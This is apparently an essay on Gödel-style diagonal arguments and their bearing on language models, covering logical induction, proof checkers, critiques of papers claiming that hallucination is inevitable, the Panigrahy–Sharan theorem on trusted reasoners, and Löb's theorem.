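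Gödel's theorem need not apply to a convergent experimental logic, because there may be no program that lists its theorems. But Jeroslow proved that if such a logic is consistent, contains PA and is closed under deduction, it still fails to prove some true statement of the form "program P never halts".

To see why, suppose it proved all such truths. It would then also prove every true statement of the form "from some stage on, this never happens", because each follows from the statement that a search starting at the right stage never halts. Let E be a sentence equivalent to "from some stage on, the logic never accepts E".

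1. Suppose E is not a theorem. Then from some stage on the logic never accepts it. This is a truth of the kind the logic proves, and it is equivalent to E, so E is a theorem after all.
2. Suppose E is a theorem. Then from some stage on the logic never lacks a particular justification for E. The logic proves this truth too. But it contradicts E, so the logic is inconsistent.

The ability to revise therefore does not give a reasoner all the truths of arithmetic, but it does let the reasoner eventually settle on a verdict for every sentence, which no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can do. One method goes through a list of all sentences. It accepts the first one provisionally, searches for a contradiction between it and PA, and switches to the sentence's negation if it finds one. It tests the second sentence against PA together with its current verdict on the first, and so on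 down the list, restarting the later tests whenever an earlier verdict changes. Each verdict changes only finitely many times, so every sentence gets a final verdict, and these verdicts are consistent if PA is.

Some of these sentences are false. Salehi and Seraji point out in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2015) that, by Jeroslow's theorem, no complete theory of this sort contains every true statement that a program never halts. Because the theory is complete, it must contain the false claim that one of these programs halts. For example, if the first sentence on the list is "PA is inconsistent", the method accepts this false sentence and never withdraws it, because by the second incompleteness theorem it never leads to a contradiction with PA.

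Self-correction also changes what a system can prove about its own consistency. In *Peano's Smart Children*, Visser (1989) studied systems that have the same theorems as PA but include a procedure for correcting themselves. These systems prove their own consistency, whereas PA cannot prove its own. This gives no new reason to trust the underlying axioms, and the same is true of the machine Lucas considered, which rejects the longer of two conflicting proofs.

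A series of retrained language models looks a little like an experimental logic, because each version drops some of the assertions of the one before. But ordinary training does not guarantee that the verdicts converge or remain consistent with each other, so Jeroslow's theorem does not automatically apply to the series.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Mathematicians also have degrees of confidence in statements that nobody has proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy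 can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that kept underpricing true statements that follow an easily recognisable pattern would fail, because a trader could keep buying them at a profit.

Suppose the language is that of arithmetic and the separate process proves the theorems of PA. Choose any computable function f, however fast it grows. On day n, the logical inductor assigns some probability to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if PA is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. But the probability of the general statement that PA is consistent approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor disproves that statement, and a logical inductor never becomes certain about such statements.

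A much simpler program could also reach high confidence about proofs of limited length by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction, but it would be wrong about any inconsistent theory whose contradiction it had not yet found. A logical inductor can do better because it learns from patterns as well as checking proofs one by one. Given a sequence of inconsistent theories that a program can efficiently write down, it comes to assign high probability to the inconsistency of the nth theory by day n, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

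Garrabrant and colleagues also tested their construction on sentences similar to D. For each day n, take a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80% on that day. The probabilities approach 80%. If they stayed clearly below 80%, the sentences would be true and traders would profit by buying them; if they stayed clearly above, the sentences would be false and traders would profit by selling them. The probability ends up so close to 80% that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. Each sentence is still either true or false, and anyone who calculates that day's probability precisely enough can find out which. The diagonal argument still applies to the inductor, but the inductor can avoid the confident mistakes that M has to make if it answers "yes" or "no".

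A logical inductor's confidence in itself takes a similar form. Its probability for a sentence, on the condition that it will later give that sentence more than 95%, is roughly at least 95%, except for sentences like those just described. This confidence is an expectation that its later opinions will be better informed, not a proof of consistency.

These theorems describe what happens in the long run but give no useful bounds on how long it takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Training a language model does not ensure that it meets the trading condition. Still, the results show that a computable reasoner can come to trust arithmetic for every practical purpose without proving that arithmetic is consistent. Human mathematicians may well be in the same position.

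### Predictors that always fail somewhere

Language models are first trained to predict text, and diagonal arguments also apply to prediction. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. In his terms, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) first showed that every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the symbols before it, so the predictor is wrong every time. If the predictor guesses at random, each symbol is the one it is less likely to choose, and it does no better than a coin toss. As with D, a second program can easily predict the sequence by running a copy of the first predictor and reversing its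 guesses.

He then asked which predictors can learn every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate. Such predictors exist for every n, but their programs must be at least roughly n bits long. A shorter predictor would fail on the sequence that always contradicts its predictions, which a program only slightly longer than its own can generate. So no short program can be a powerful predictor in this sense, even with unlimited time and data.

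The next step involves Gödel's theorem. For any suitable formal system F, there is a limit m such that, when n is larger than m, F cannot prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity n. Suppose F did prove this for some program. A short search program could then go through the proofs of F, find the first one of this kind and print the predictor it describes. The search program needs only F and the number n, which takes about log n bits. For large n, it would therefore be a very short description of a predictor that has no description much shorter than n bits, which is a contradiction. Legg states the result for consistent systems, but this proof also requires F to be right about the predictors it certifies, which follows if F is sound. He estimated that m is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of F.

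Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This fits how engineers train and test language models without first proving that they will work. But his theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, which a language model doesn't need to do. The sequences that make the task hard are also extremely slow to compute. Legg showed that one simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough, and that the same holds for even more generous time limits. Sequences outside these limits are unlikely to appear in training data. The simple predictor is itself far too slow to use, so the practical difficulty is the amount of computation prediction takes, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that.

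### Adding a proof checker

Many systems now combine a language model with a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows its rules. The theorems these combinations certify do come from a formal system. In September 2026 the independent researcher Fabio Buono argued that incompleteness therefore applies to the combination, even if it doesn't apply to the model alone.

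*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) describes a language model as a finite table of rules, each extending one particular text by one particular token. Buono claims that every consistent and sufficiently expressive system of finitely many rules has at least one theorem it cannot produce by itself, the one that asserts the system's own limits. He concedes that a language model may not meet these conditions, since it can contradict itself across prompts and may be unable to represent its own rules. But a proof checker can supply the missing expressive power, so he applies his theorem to the model and the checker together. He adds that redesigning the checker cannot remove the limit, because each new combination has its own undecidable sentence.

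The central conclusion is correct, but it follows from Gödel's theorem without most of this apparatus. Whatever the model writes, the model and Lean together certify only statements that have proofs in Lean. If Lean's logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so no model can find such a proof, regardless of its parameters, training or contradictions. The same limit applies to a person who submits proofs to Lean, and Buono accepts that humans share it.

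Buono's general proof has several faults. He merges the model's rules with the checker's and infers that the combined system is consistent if both parts are and the rules connecting them cause no trouble, which is not always true. If PA is sound, then PA with the axiom "PA is consistent" and PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" are both consistent, but merging them gives a contradiction. A checker is better understood as a filter, so the consistency of the certified theorems depends only on the checker. Buono also says that a program can decide what his systems can derive because it can list all their derivations. Listing is not enough, because a program that lists the theorems of PA will eventually confirm any theorem but may search forever when a sentence is not one.

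PA can formulate and prove an exact statement of one of its own limits, which contradicts the further claim that no system can do so. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) explains that the usual proof of the second theorem can be carried out inside the theory it is about. PA therefore proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove that PA is consistent", and a language model could write out this proof for a checker to confirm. PA cannot prove the same statement without the condition.

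Buono also warns that attackers could exploit the sentences that a combined system cannot settle. But incompleteness gives an attacker no way to obtain a certificate for an unsafe program, because the checker issues no certificate for a statement that has no proof. Someone who runs only certified programs may, however, have to reject a safe program because the system cannot prove it safe.

A version of D helps to distinguish what a model working with a checker can't prove from what the checker can't prove at all. Let D* be true exactly when a particular model working with Lean fails to certify D* within an hour. If Lean certifies only truths, the model and Lean never certify D* in that time, so D* is true. But Lean's logic can prove D*, since the failed run is a finite calculation. Another model, or the same one with more time, could in principle submit that proof, although it would be enormous.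 By contrast, no model can get Lean to accept a proof that Lean's logic is consistent, however much time the model has. Someone would first have to add a new axiom to Lean, and would need a reason from outside Lean to believe that axiom.

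## Proofs that every language model must hallucinate

The sentence D defeats one fixed model on one artificial question. Since 2024, several papers have extended this kind of construction and concluded that no language model can be free of hallucination. The best known, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), proves three theorems and concludes that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models, whatever their architecture, training or prompts.

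### The formal definition of hallucination

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a total computable function, which takes any string of text and returns another string after finitely many steps. They represent the truth as a second function, f, which assigns exactly one correct answer to every input. During training, the model is given a series of questions with f's answers and changes a little after each one, passing through a series of states. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, in every one of these states, its answer differs from f's on at least one input.

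In ordinary use, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The formal definition is much stricter, because a single mismatch with f among infinitely many possible inputs counts as hallucination. "I don't know" is a mismatch unless f gives the same reply, and a correct answer worded differently from f's is also a mismatch. The definition is lenient about training, however, because a model may make any finite number of mistakes during it as long as some later state matches f on every input.

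### The three theorems

Xu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for any collection of models a program can list, there is a computable f with respect to which every model in the collection hallucinates. Such a collection can include every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, which they say covers all existing language models. The proof is a diagonal argument, which works the same way with three models and three questions.

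| | Legs on a spider | Moons of Mars | 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **8** | 2 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 8 | **1** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 2 | **2** |
| f | 9 | 2 | 3 |

Adding one to each answer in bold gives f's answers. So f differs from model 1 on spiders, from model 2 on Mars and from model 3 on 1 + 1. If the list is infinite, f's answer to question n is model n's answer plus one, so no model on the list matches f on every question. A program can calculate f by running the models, so f is computable.

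In the full proof, each row is one training state of one model. The training examples come from f, and the proof uses the trained states to define f. To avoid circularity, Xu and colleagues number the states so that the proof reaches a state trained on j examples only after choosing f's answers to those j questions. Each state therefore fails on a question that was not in its training data.

Theorem 2 extends the failures to infinitely many questions. Here f's answer to question n has to differ from the answers of models 1 to n, which is always possible because there are infinitely many strings. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, and model 100 is wrong about every question from the hundredth on.

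Theorem 3 applies both results to a list containing only one model. For every computable model, there is a computable f that the model never learns. No single computable f can play this role for every computable model, because a program that calculates f is itself a language model by the definition, and it never hallucinates with respect to f.

Xu and colleagues also prove a less noticed positive theorem. For any collection of computable functions that a program can list, some model can learn every function in the collection from finitely many examples. It can do so by going through the list and answering according to the first function that fits all the examples so far. If a program can calculate the right answers to people's questions in polynomial time, a model could therefore learn to give them without hallucinating, even in the strict sense, though it might be very slow.

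### From the theorems to the headline

Xu and colleagues apply these theorems to real language models by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. This is right in a narrow sense, because for every fixed model there are real questions, such as D, that it cannot answer correctly. But the theorems do not support the conclusion that models must go on saying false things about medicine, history or the law, which is what people will take "hallucination is inevitable" to mean.

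The proof constructs f to disagree with every model and gives no reason to think that f resembles the facts. In the table, model 1 answers all three questions correctly. It counts as hallucinating only because f gives spiders nine legs and makes 1 + 1 equal 3. One could also let f agree with the facts on the first trillion trillion questions and begin the diagonal construction after that. All three theorems would still hold, so they are compatible with a model that correctly answers every question that anyone will ever ask.

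The paper's definition also counts declining to answer as a hallucination. In one of its examples, a model has learned how the first 2n items in an ordering compare, and must then say which of two new items comes first. The proof puts them in the opposite order to the one the model gives. The training examples give no information about the new items, so a careful reasoner would decline to answer.

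Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the same point about a model that always says "I don't know". But once a model answers any question outside its training data, Xu and colleagues write, "it will hallucinate in some formal world". This is true only because they allow any function f to serve as the truth. If a model answers mathematical questions only when Lean has accepted a proof, and otherwise declines, it can be wrong only if f counts a proved theorem as false.

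As with D, the proof requires only that a program can calculate the model's answers. If mechanism is true, a program can calculate human answers too, so for every mathematician there is some computable f that he or she gets wrong infinitely often. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes the related point that people also generalise wrongly from their experience. So the theorems cannot show that models are less reliable than people unless one already assumes that human answers are not computable.

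Xu and colleagues exempt models that consult search engines, databases or calculators, because these tools supply information about f that does not come from training examples. ChatGPT already had such tools when they wrote the paper. The exemption is odd because a calculator can make a model right about one particular f, but the model and calculator together are still a computable function, so there is another f that they get wrong. If the theorems were a good reason to distrust a model without tools, they would apply equally to a model with them.

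### Three experiments

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues also tested five models on three tasks. Their theory suggested that the first two would be difficult. In the first task, a model had to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b, or from a, b and c. The researchers prompted it to answer directly and not to write a program. Each model had three attempts at each length and passed if any attempt listed all the right strings and no others. The table gives the greatest length each model passed. The tests went up to length 7 for two letters and length 5 for three.

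| Model | Letters a, b | Letters a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 6 | 5 |

GPT-4 Turbo's success with three letters at length 5 was fragile, because it failed the same task with the letters x, y and z. All five models failed at length 7 with two letters, where the answer has 128 strings and 896 characters.

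The theory predicts eventual failure because the number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so no model with a polynomial time limit can write them all out for every length. But 128 short strings are far too few to reach such a limit. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the models failed on answers much shorter than the texts they could handle. The failures show that these models were unreliable at a simple clerical task, and would have been just as likely if the theorem were false.

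A second experiment gave the models an unfamiliar notation for "less than", with examples that ordered the binary numbers up to 8 or up to 16. The models then judged ten statements about pairs of numbers. In some tests both numbers had appeared in the examples, and the answer followed by chaining the examples together. In others at least one number was new, and a model could also pass by answering "unknown" to all ten statements. Every model failed every version. When the answer followed from the examples, the models failed at elementary reasoning, whereas in the theorem about orderings the examples leave the answer open. When a number was new, the experimenters accepted "unknown" for all ten statements, even though that reply is a hallucination under their own definition.

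In the last task, which Xu and colleagues chose because a model can provably learn it, the models had to return the first, second or fifth character of a string. All the models did well on the first character, but none could reliably find the fifth in strings of 256 characters or more. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models had either seen too few suitable examples or not reached the theoretical limits of their abilities. That seems right, and it applies to all three experiments. The errors came from the models' training and design, and better models could avoid them without contradicting any of the theorems.

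### Gödel and the halting problem at every stage

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argued in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* that every stage of a language model's work, from collecting training data to checking the finished answer, has some probability of producing a hallucination. They claimed that no improvement can reduce this probability to zero, appealing to Gödel's first theorem for the training data and to undecidable problems for the other stages.

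For the training data, Banerjee and colleagues consider a sentence stating that there are true facts outside the model's data, and suppose that the model outputs it. If the sentence is false, the model has said something false. If it is true, they argue, it is itself a fact outside the data, so nothing in the data can verify it and it also counts as a hallucination. The sentence is plainly true, and Gödel's theorem is not needed to show this, because there are infinitely many truths about numbers and no finite dataset lists them all. But data can verify facts outside it. The axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), for example, prove infinitely many theorems that nobody has written down. Gödel's theorem concerns truths that do not follow from the axioms, whereas this argument concerns truths that are merely not listed in the data.

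The next stage is retrieval, in which the model has to find the right fact in its data. Banerjee and colleagues express this as the problem of deciding whether a given program accepts one particular string and no other, and show that it is undecidable. (Their proof confuses accepting a string with accepting only that string, but this is easy to repair.) They conclude that models cannot retrieve facts with complete accuracy, but this does not follow. Undecidability means that no single method can check every possible program, and a particular program may still be completely accurate. For example, a program that looks up capital cities in a correct table always retrieves the right one. The same objection applies to their argument about understanding what the user wants, which takes the same form.

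Their argument about writing the answer relies on the halting problem. A suitably idealized language model can simulate any Turing machine, so no program can always predict whether such a model will stop. They infer that a model cannot predict what it will write, that it "can generate anything at all", and that it can therefore generate falsehoods. But a program can be unpredictable without being able to produce every output. Consider a program that runs any other program it is given and prints "done" if that program stops. Nobody can always predict whether it will print "done", but it will never print anything else.

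A better reason to think that a model can produce any text is that language models usually give every possible token a probability above zero. If the software picks tokens at random from the full range, any finite text has some chance of appearing. This argument doesn't depend on the halting problem, and it fails if the software always picks the most probable token. The chance of a particular falsehood may also be far too small to matter.

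For the final stage, Banerjee and colleagues imagine a fact-checker that can compare the model's answer with an ideal model's answer, and they claim to prove that the fact-checker cannot always correct the model's answer in a finite number of steps. Their proof lets the "answer" come from an arbitrary program that may never finish, whereas a real fact-checker receives a finished text. If it also has the ideal answer, as they assume, it can replace the text with that answer.

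Banerjee and colleagues illustrated the argument with a single prompt. They asked for a five-word sentence preceded by a notice that five words remained, another notice before that one, and so on for as long as possible. They say the correct response is infinitely long and has no beginning. None of the models they tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, produced it, and they took this to confirm every part of their theory. But no person could write that response either, and the best reply would have been to explain why the task is impossible.

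*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) contains one sound result about errors, based on the halting problem. A model that always answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program halts must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, one could store the correct answers for those in a table, use the model for the rest, and so solve the halting problem. This is more convincing than an argument from a diagonal f, because whether a program halts is a real question with the same answer for every model. But the result holds only if the model is not allowed to abstain. A system can avoid error by running the program for an hour, then answering "yes" if it has halted and "I don't know" otherwise.

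Mohsin and colleagues also repeat the diagonal proof, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) restates all three theorems from Xu and colleagues. (The proof of infinitely many failures in Mohsin and colleagues contains a slip. It is supposed to return to each model again and again by means of the number k mod (k + 1), but that number is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once.)

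### Infinitely many failures, with a tiny probability

The most direct reply came from Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the diagonal theorems and prove a stronger one. In their version, the truth is defined by assigning each question a nonempty set of acceptable answers. For the question of whether the continuum hypothesis is true, the set might include the answer that the usual axioms do not settle it. They show that every computable model fails infinitely often on a single such assignment. No program can calculate this assignment, whereas the f of Xu and colleagues is always computable.

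They object that the number of questions a model gets wrong does not determine how often it is wrong. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter an error less than once in a million questions. Theorem 2 guarantees no more errors than these for model 21 on the list.

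Suzuki and colleagues then prove that a low error rate is always achievable. In outline, their theorem is this:

There is a training procedure that, given enough data, almost certainly makes the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the truth is and however often users ask each question.

The theorem assumes that the training questions are independent samples from the same distribution as the questions users will ask, and that every answer in the training data is acceptable. Knowing in advance how much data is enough also requires a guarantee about the length of the questions, for example that at most one in 200 has more than twenty characters. Without such a guarantee, some amount of data is still enough for each distribution, but no fixed amount is enough for all of them.

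Nobody would use the proof's procedure. It stores every training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when that question comes up again, and returns empty text for any other question. With enough data, it will have seen nearly all the short questions that people are at all likely to ask, and the guarantee ensures that long questions are rare.

The number of training examples that counts as "enough" is huge because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. The formula in the proof requires more than 10³⁴ examples for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the guarantee of one long question in 200, and a target of about 1% for both the rate of hallucination and the risk of an unlucky training set. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and a trillion is 10¹².

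Suzuki and colleagues prove that a cleverer procedure would not avoid this problem, because the amount of data any procedure needs also grows exponentially with a length that depends on the guarantee. With less data, every procedure is wrong at least half the time on average for some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions. If the correct answers can be anything at all, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to the next, and memorising is as good as any other method. The answers to real questions are related, so someone who has learned to add does not need to see every sum. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that an explanation of how models succeed with realistic amounts of data has to use the structure of natural language, which they deliberately leave out of their theorem.

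So the theorem does not show that real models will become reliable. Training data contains mistakes, and people ask about things that happened after the data was collected. A low average rate is also little comfort if someone is deliberately searching for inputs on which the model fails. What Suzuki and colleagues do establish is that the diagonal theorems set no minimum on how often a model is wrong. If a model hallucinates often, the explanation must lie in its data, its algorithm or the amount of computation available. (Statistical arguments can give minimum error rates, but they start from the training data and not from a diagonal construction.)

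The memorising procedure also shows that Theorem 3 does not prove that every language model must hallucinate in the ordinary sense. The procedure is computable, so the theorem applies to it. But if its training answers are correct, it never gives a false answer, and it fails on infinitely many questions only because it leaves them blank.

### An impossibility theorem about combining knowledge

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves similar headline results with a quite different method. He treats a model as an auction in which internal components, each with partial knowledge, compete to influence the answer. Ideally, the answer would report the components' knowledge truthfully, show no more confidence than they supplied, involve every relevant component, and be the best one the available knowledge allows. Karpowicz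 shows that no way of combining the components can meet all four conditions when the components compete over a fact they all hold. The proof uses a theorem from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies the rules of auctions and votes.

His example is a question about the outcome of trade talks between two countries. The model has a record that the talks took place but no information about the result. It can invent an agreement, or it can give the information it has and state that the rest is missing, which may disappoint the user. Chatbot designers are familiar with this conflict between accuracy and satisfying the user. But the second reply contains nothing false, so the example does not show that a model has to hallucinate in the ordinary sense.

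A second version of the result deals with components that report probabilities. Suppose that one component gives a token a 90% probability of coming next, another gives it 50%, the model averages these to 70%, and the token does occur. A common penalty for forecasts is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The penalty for the averaged forecast is about 0.36, while the average of the two components' penalties is about 0.40. Such a gap appears whenever the components give different probabilities to the token that occurs. Karpowicz interprets the gap as confidence that the components did not supply, and he defines hallucination as this kind of excess confidence. One could equally describe the gap as the ordinary benefit of averaging forecasts, and it arises even when the answer is true.

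Karpowicz writes that his theorems do not prove that every model or every query must fail, and that the conflict disappears in the first two versions when the components do not compete or disagree. In a third version, about the way language models add up internal signals, the gap is always there, but its size depends on how one divides the model into components. Dividing the model differently changes the gap without changing the model's output. Karpowicz compares his results with Gödel's theorem and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as analogies, and none of his proofs depends on these comparisons.

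## Self-trust and the verification of AI systems

Most of the theorems about hallucination count "I don't know" as an error. The most careful recent relative of Lucas's argument lets a system decline any question and still finds a limit. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider a system A that either solves a problem or abstains, and define three properties it could have:

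- A is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. If A answers at random, it must have no chance at all of giving a wrong answer.
- A group of people trusts A if each of them assumes that A is accurate. They may have proved this, inferred it from tests, or be mistaken.
- A is a human-level reasoner if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, A has some chance of solving it too.

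Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three.

### A program that loops if A approves it

Their main example is the task of deciding whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it eventually stops on every input. A can reply "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always replies in the end and always gives the same reply to the same question. Now take this program:

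> Ask A whether this program is well-behaved. If A replies "well-behaved", loop for ever. Otherwise, stop.

If A classifies the program as well-behaved, the program loops forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore returns a different answer, and the program stops. So the program is well-behaved, but A cannot classify it that way. This reasoning gives anyone who assumes that A is accurate a short proof that the program stops. A cannot solve this problem, so it is not a human-level reasoner.

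In this simple case nobody needs to trust A, because anyone can run the program and see that it stops, as with the sentence D. The general proof also covers systems that sometimes never reply, and it uses a program that can't be checked by running it. This new program takes as input another program P and a transcript of A at work. If the transcript is genuine and ends with A classifying P as well-behaved, the new program runs P on that same input and adds "Not" to the front of P's output. Otherwise it stops at once.

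If A is accurate, P stops whenever A has called it well-behaved, so the new program always stops. But suppose there were a transcript in which A called the new program itself well-behaved. On the input consisting of itself and that transcript, the program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. (Panigrahy and Sharan write that A can never call this program well-behaved. An inaccurate A can, and the program would then keep calling itself for ever. The slip does not affect the theorem, which is about accurate systems.)

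Whether this program always stops depends on whether A is right about infinitely many other programs. Claiming that it always stops is therefore nearly the same as claiming that A is accurate, much as asserting the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic (PA) amounts to asserting that PA is consistent.

### Time limits and probabilities

A second version of the theorem sets a time limit of T steps. The program runs A to determine whether the program itself will stop within T steps. If A outputs "no", the program stops; otherwise it loops forever. If A is accurate, the program does not stop within the limit, because it could do so only after A had output "no", which would then be wrong. This proof is a few lines long however large T is. But A cannot give the correct answer until almost T steps have passed, because an earlier "no" would make the program stop within the limit. If T is a trillion,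 A needs about a trillion steps to reach the answer, while someone who trusts A can reach it at once. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to route-finding by treating each state of the running program as a point on a map and asking whether any route leads to a state in which the program has stopped.

A third version relaxes accuracy to a kind of calibration. A may randomize its answers, but if it outputs "halts" with probability p, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". This differs from ordinary calibration because p is how often A gives the answer when asked repeatedly, not a stated confidence.

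The program for this version repeatedly runs A on the program's own text to test whether p, the probability that A outputs "halts", is greater than one half. If the test finds that it is, the program loops forever, and if the test finds that it is not, the program stops. The test is wrong at most 1% of the time, unless p is exactly one half.

| How often A says "halts" | What the program does | Is A calibrated? |
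|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Loops with probability at least 0.99 | No |
| Exactly half the time | Halts with probability at most 0.1 | No |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | Halts with probability at least 0.99 | No |
| Never | Halts with probability at least 0.99 | Possibly |

So if A is calibrated and always finishes, it never gives the right answer, "halts", although the program provably halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains on this program. Their proof does not quite show this, because it covers only the answer "halts". A could say "does not halt" a fifth of the time and still be within the permitted 0.25.

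### Anyone but A can give the proof

The human's proof assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, Putnam's objection to Lucas applies, because the human can prove only that the conclusion holds if A is accurate, and A can prove that too. But Panigrahy and Sharan make the assumption part of the theorem, so the theorem is correct.

The proof does not depend on a human giving it. If engineers build a second system, B, that assumes A is accurate, B can go through the same steps and correctly answer "well-behaved", because the program reacts only to A's reply. B has a troublesome program of its own, which a third system that assumes B is accurate can certify as well-behaved.

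People can be in A's position too, like the person with the button marked "yes". Suppose Anna never makes a mistake when checking whether programs stop, and a program loops for ever if she approves it within a week but otherwise stops. A colleague who trusts her can certify within that week that the program stops, but Anna can't, because her approval would make it loop. Under the definition above, Anna is not a human-level reasoner.

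The definition also makes A's status depend on what other people assume. An accurate system that nobody trusts could be a human-level reasoner without contradicting the theorem, but it would no longer qualify once somebody trusted it, even though its abilities had not changed. This makes the headline result sound more alarming than it is.

Panigrahy and Sharan write that their goal differs from that of Lucas and Penrose, and that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system or to show that it is superior. They call their results worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that problems involving calls to the system itself may not be far-fetched once systems are general enough. That seems right, since programmers already ask models to review software that calls the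 same model. But the difficulty arises only if the software does the opposite of what the review says, and few programmers have a reason to write such software.

### Löb's theorem

A cannot use the proof because it cannot safely rely on its own accuracy. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem that says exactly how far a formal system can trust itself:

> Let F be a formal system that contains PA. If F proves "if F proves S, then S is true", then F proves S.

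By Löb's theorem, a system can prove a sentence of the form "if this system proves S, then S" only if it also proves S. It therefore cannot prove such a sentence for any S it leaves undecided, though one might expect a sensible system to accept every sentence of this form.

The theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem.

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves S, then S". Let F* be F with "not S" as an extra axiom.
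2. F* then proves that F does not prove S.
3. If F does not prove S, then F* is consistent, because a contradiction in F* would give a proof of S in F. This is elementary, and F* can prove it.
4. So F* proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, F* is inconsistent.
5. A contradiction in F* gives a proof of S in F, so F proves S.

Suppose a system accepts, for every statement, that if it proves the statement, the statement is true. It then accepts that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it proves that 0 = 1, and from that it can prove every other statement. Chalmers's objection to Penrose applied the same reasoning to beliefs.

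Suppose an automatic verifier A classifies a program as well-behaved only when it finds a proof in a formal system F. If F is consistent, F cannot prove that A is accurate. A stronger system may be able to. Set theory proves that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, so a verifier that uses set theory can certify one that uses Peano arithmetic. If an AI system replaced itself only with successors whose reasoning it could prove sound, each successor would have to use weaker axioms than the last. F and another system cannot avoid this limit by proving each other's consistency, because F could then also prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

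However, for any particular text p and sentence S, PA proves "if p is a proof of S, then S". This is because PA proves S if p is a proof of S, and otherwise proves that p is not a proof of S. But PA cannot prove the general statement that covers all proofs at once.

### Can arithmetic verify itself after all?

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, uses this difference between single proofs and all proofs to argue that PA can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's result that PA does not prove the sentence Con(PA), but he thinks this sentence is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent.

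Con(PA) states that no x is the number of a proof of 0 = 1. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also hold in larger structures, called non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers". In some of these models, an extra number fits PA's formula for a proof of 0 = 1, although it does not correspond to any proof that anyone could write. Artemov argues that consistency is only about real proofs. He therefore expresses it as an infinite series of statements, "0 is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. PA proves every statement in the series.

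PA also proves the statements in the series uniformly, through what Artemov calls a selector proof. This consists of a program that constructs a PA proof of each statement, together with one PA proof that the program always succeeds. Given any PA proof d, the program finds the most complex formula in d. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. The program uses such a definition to prove that the axioms in d are true, that each step preserves truth, and that d therefore does not end in 0 = 1. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extended the method to set theory.

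The dispute is about whether this counts as a proof of consistency in PA. PA proves that, for every x, the selector gives a PA proof that x is not a proof of 0 = 1. Concluding that no x is a proof of 0 = 1 requires the further assumption that what PA proves is true. PA can take this step for each particular x, but not for all of them together. Calling the whole series a theorem of PA changes the ordinary meaning of "PA proves". The appeal to non-standard models is also open to doubt, because Con(PA), like any other sentence of arithmetic, is ordinarily understood to be about the standard numbers, and means only that none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1.

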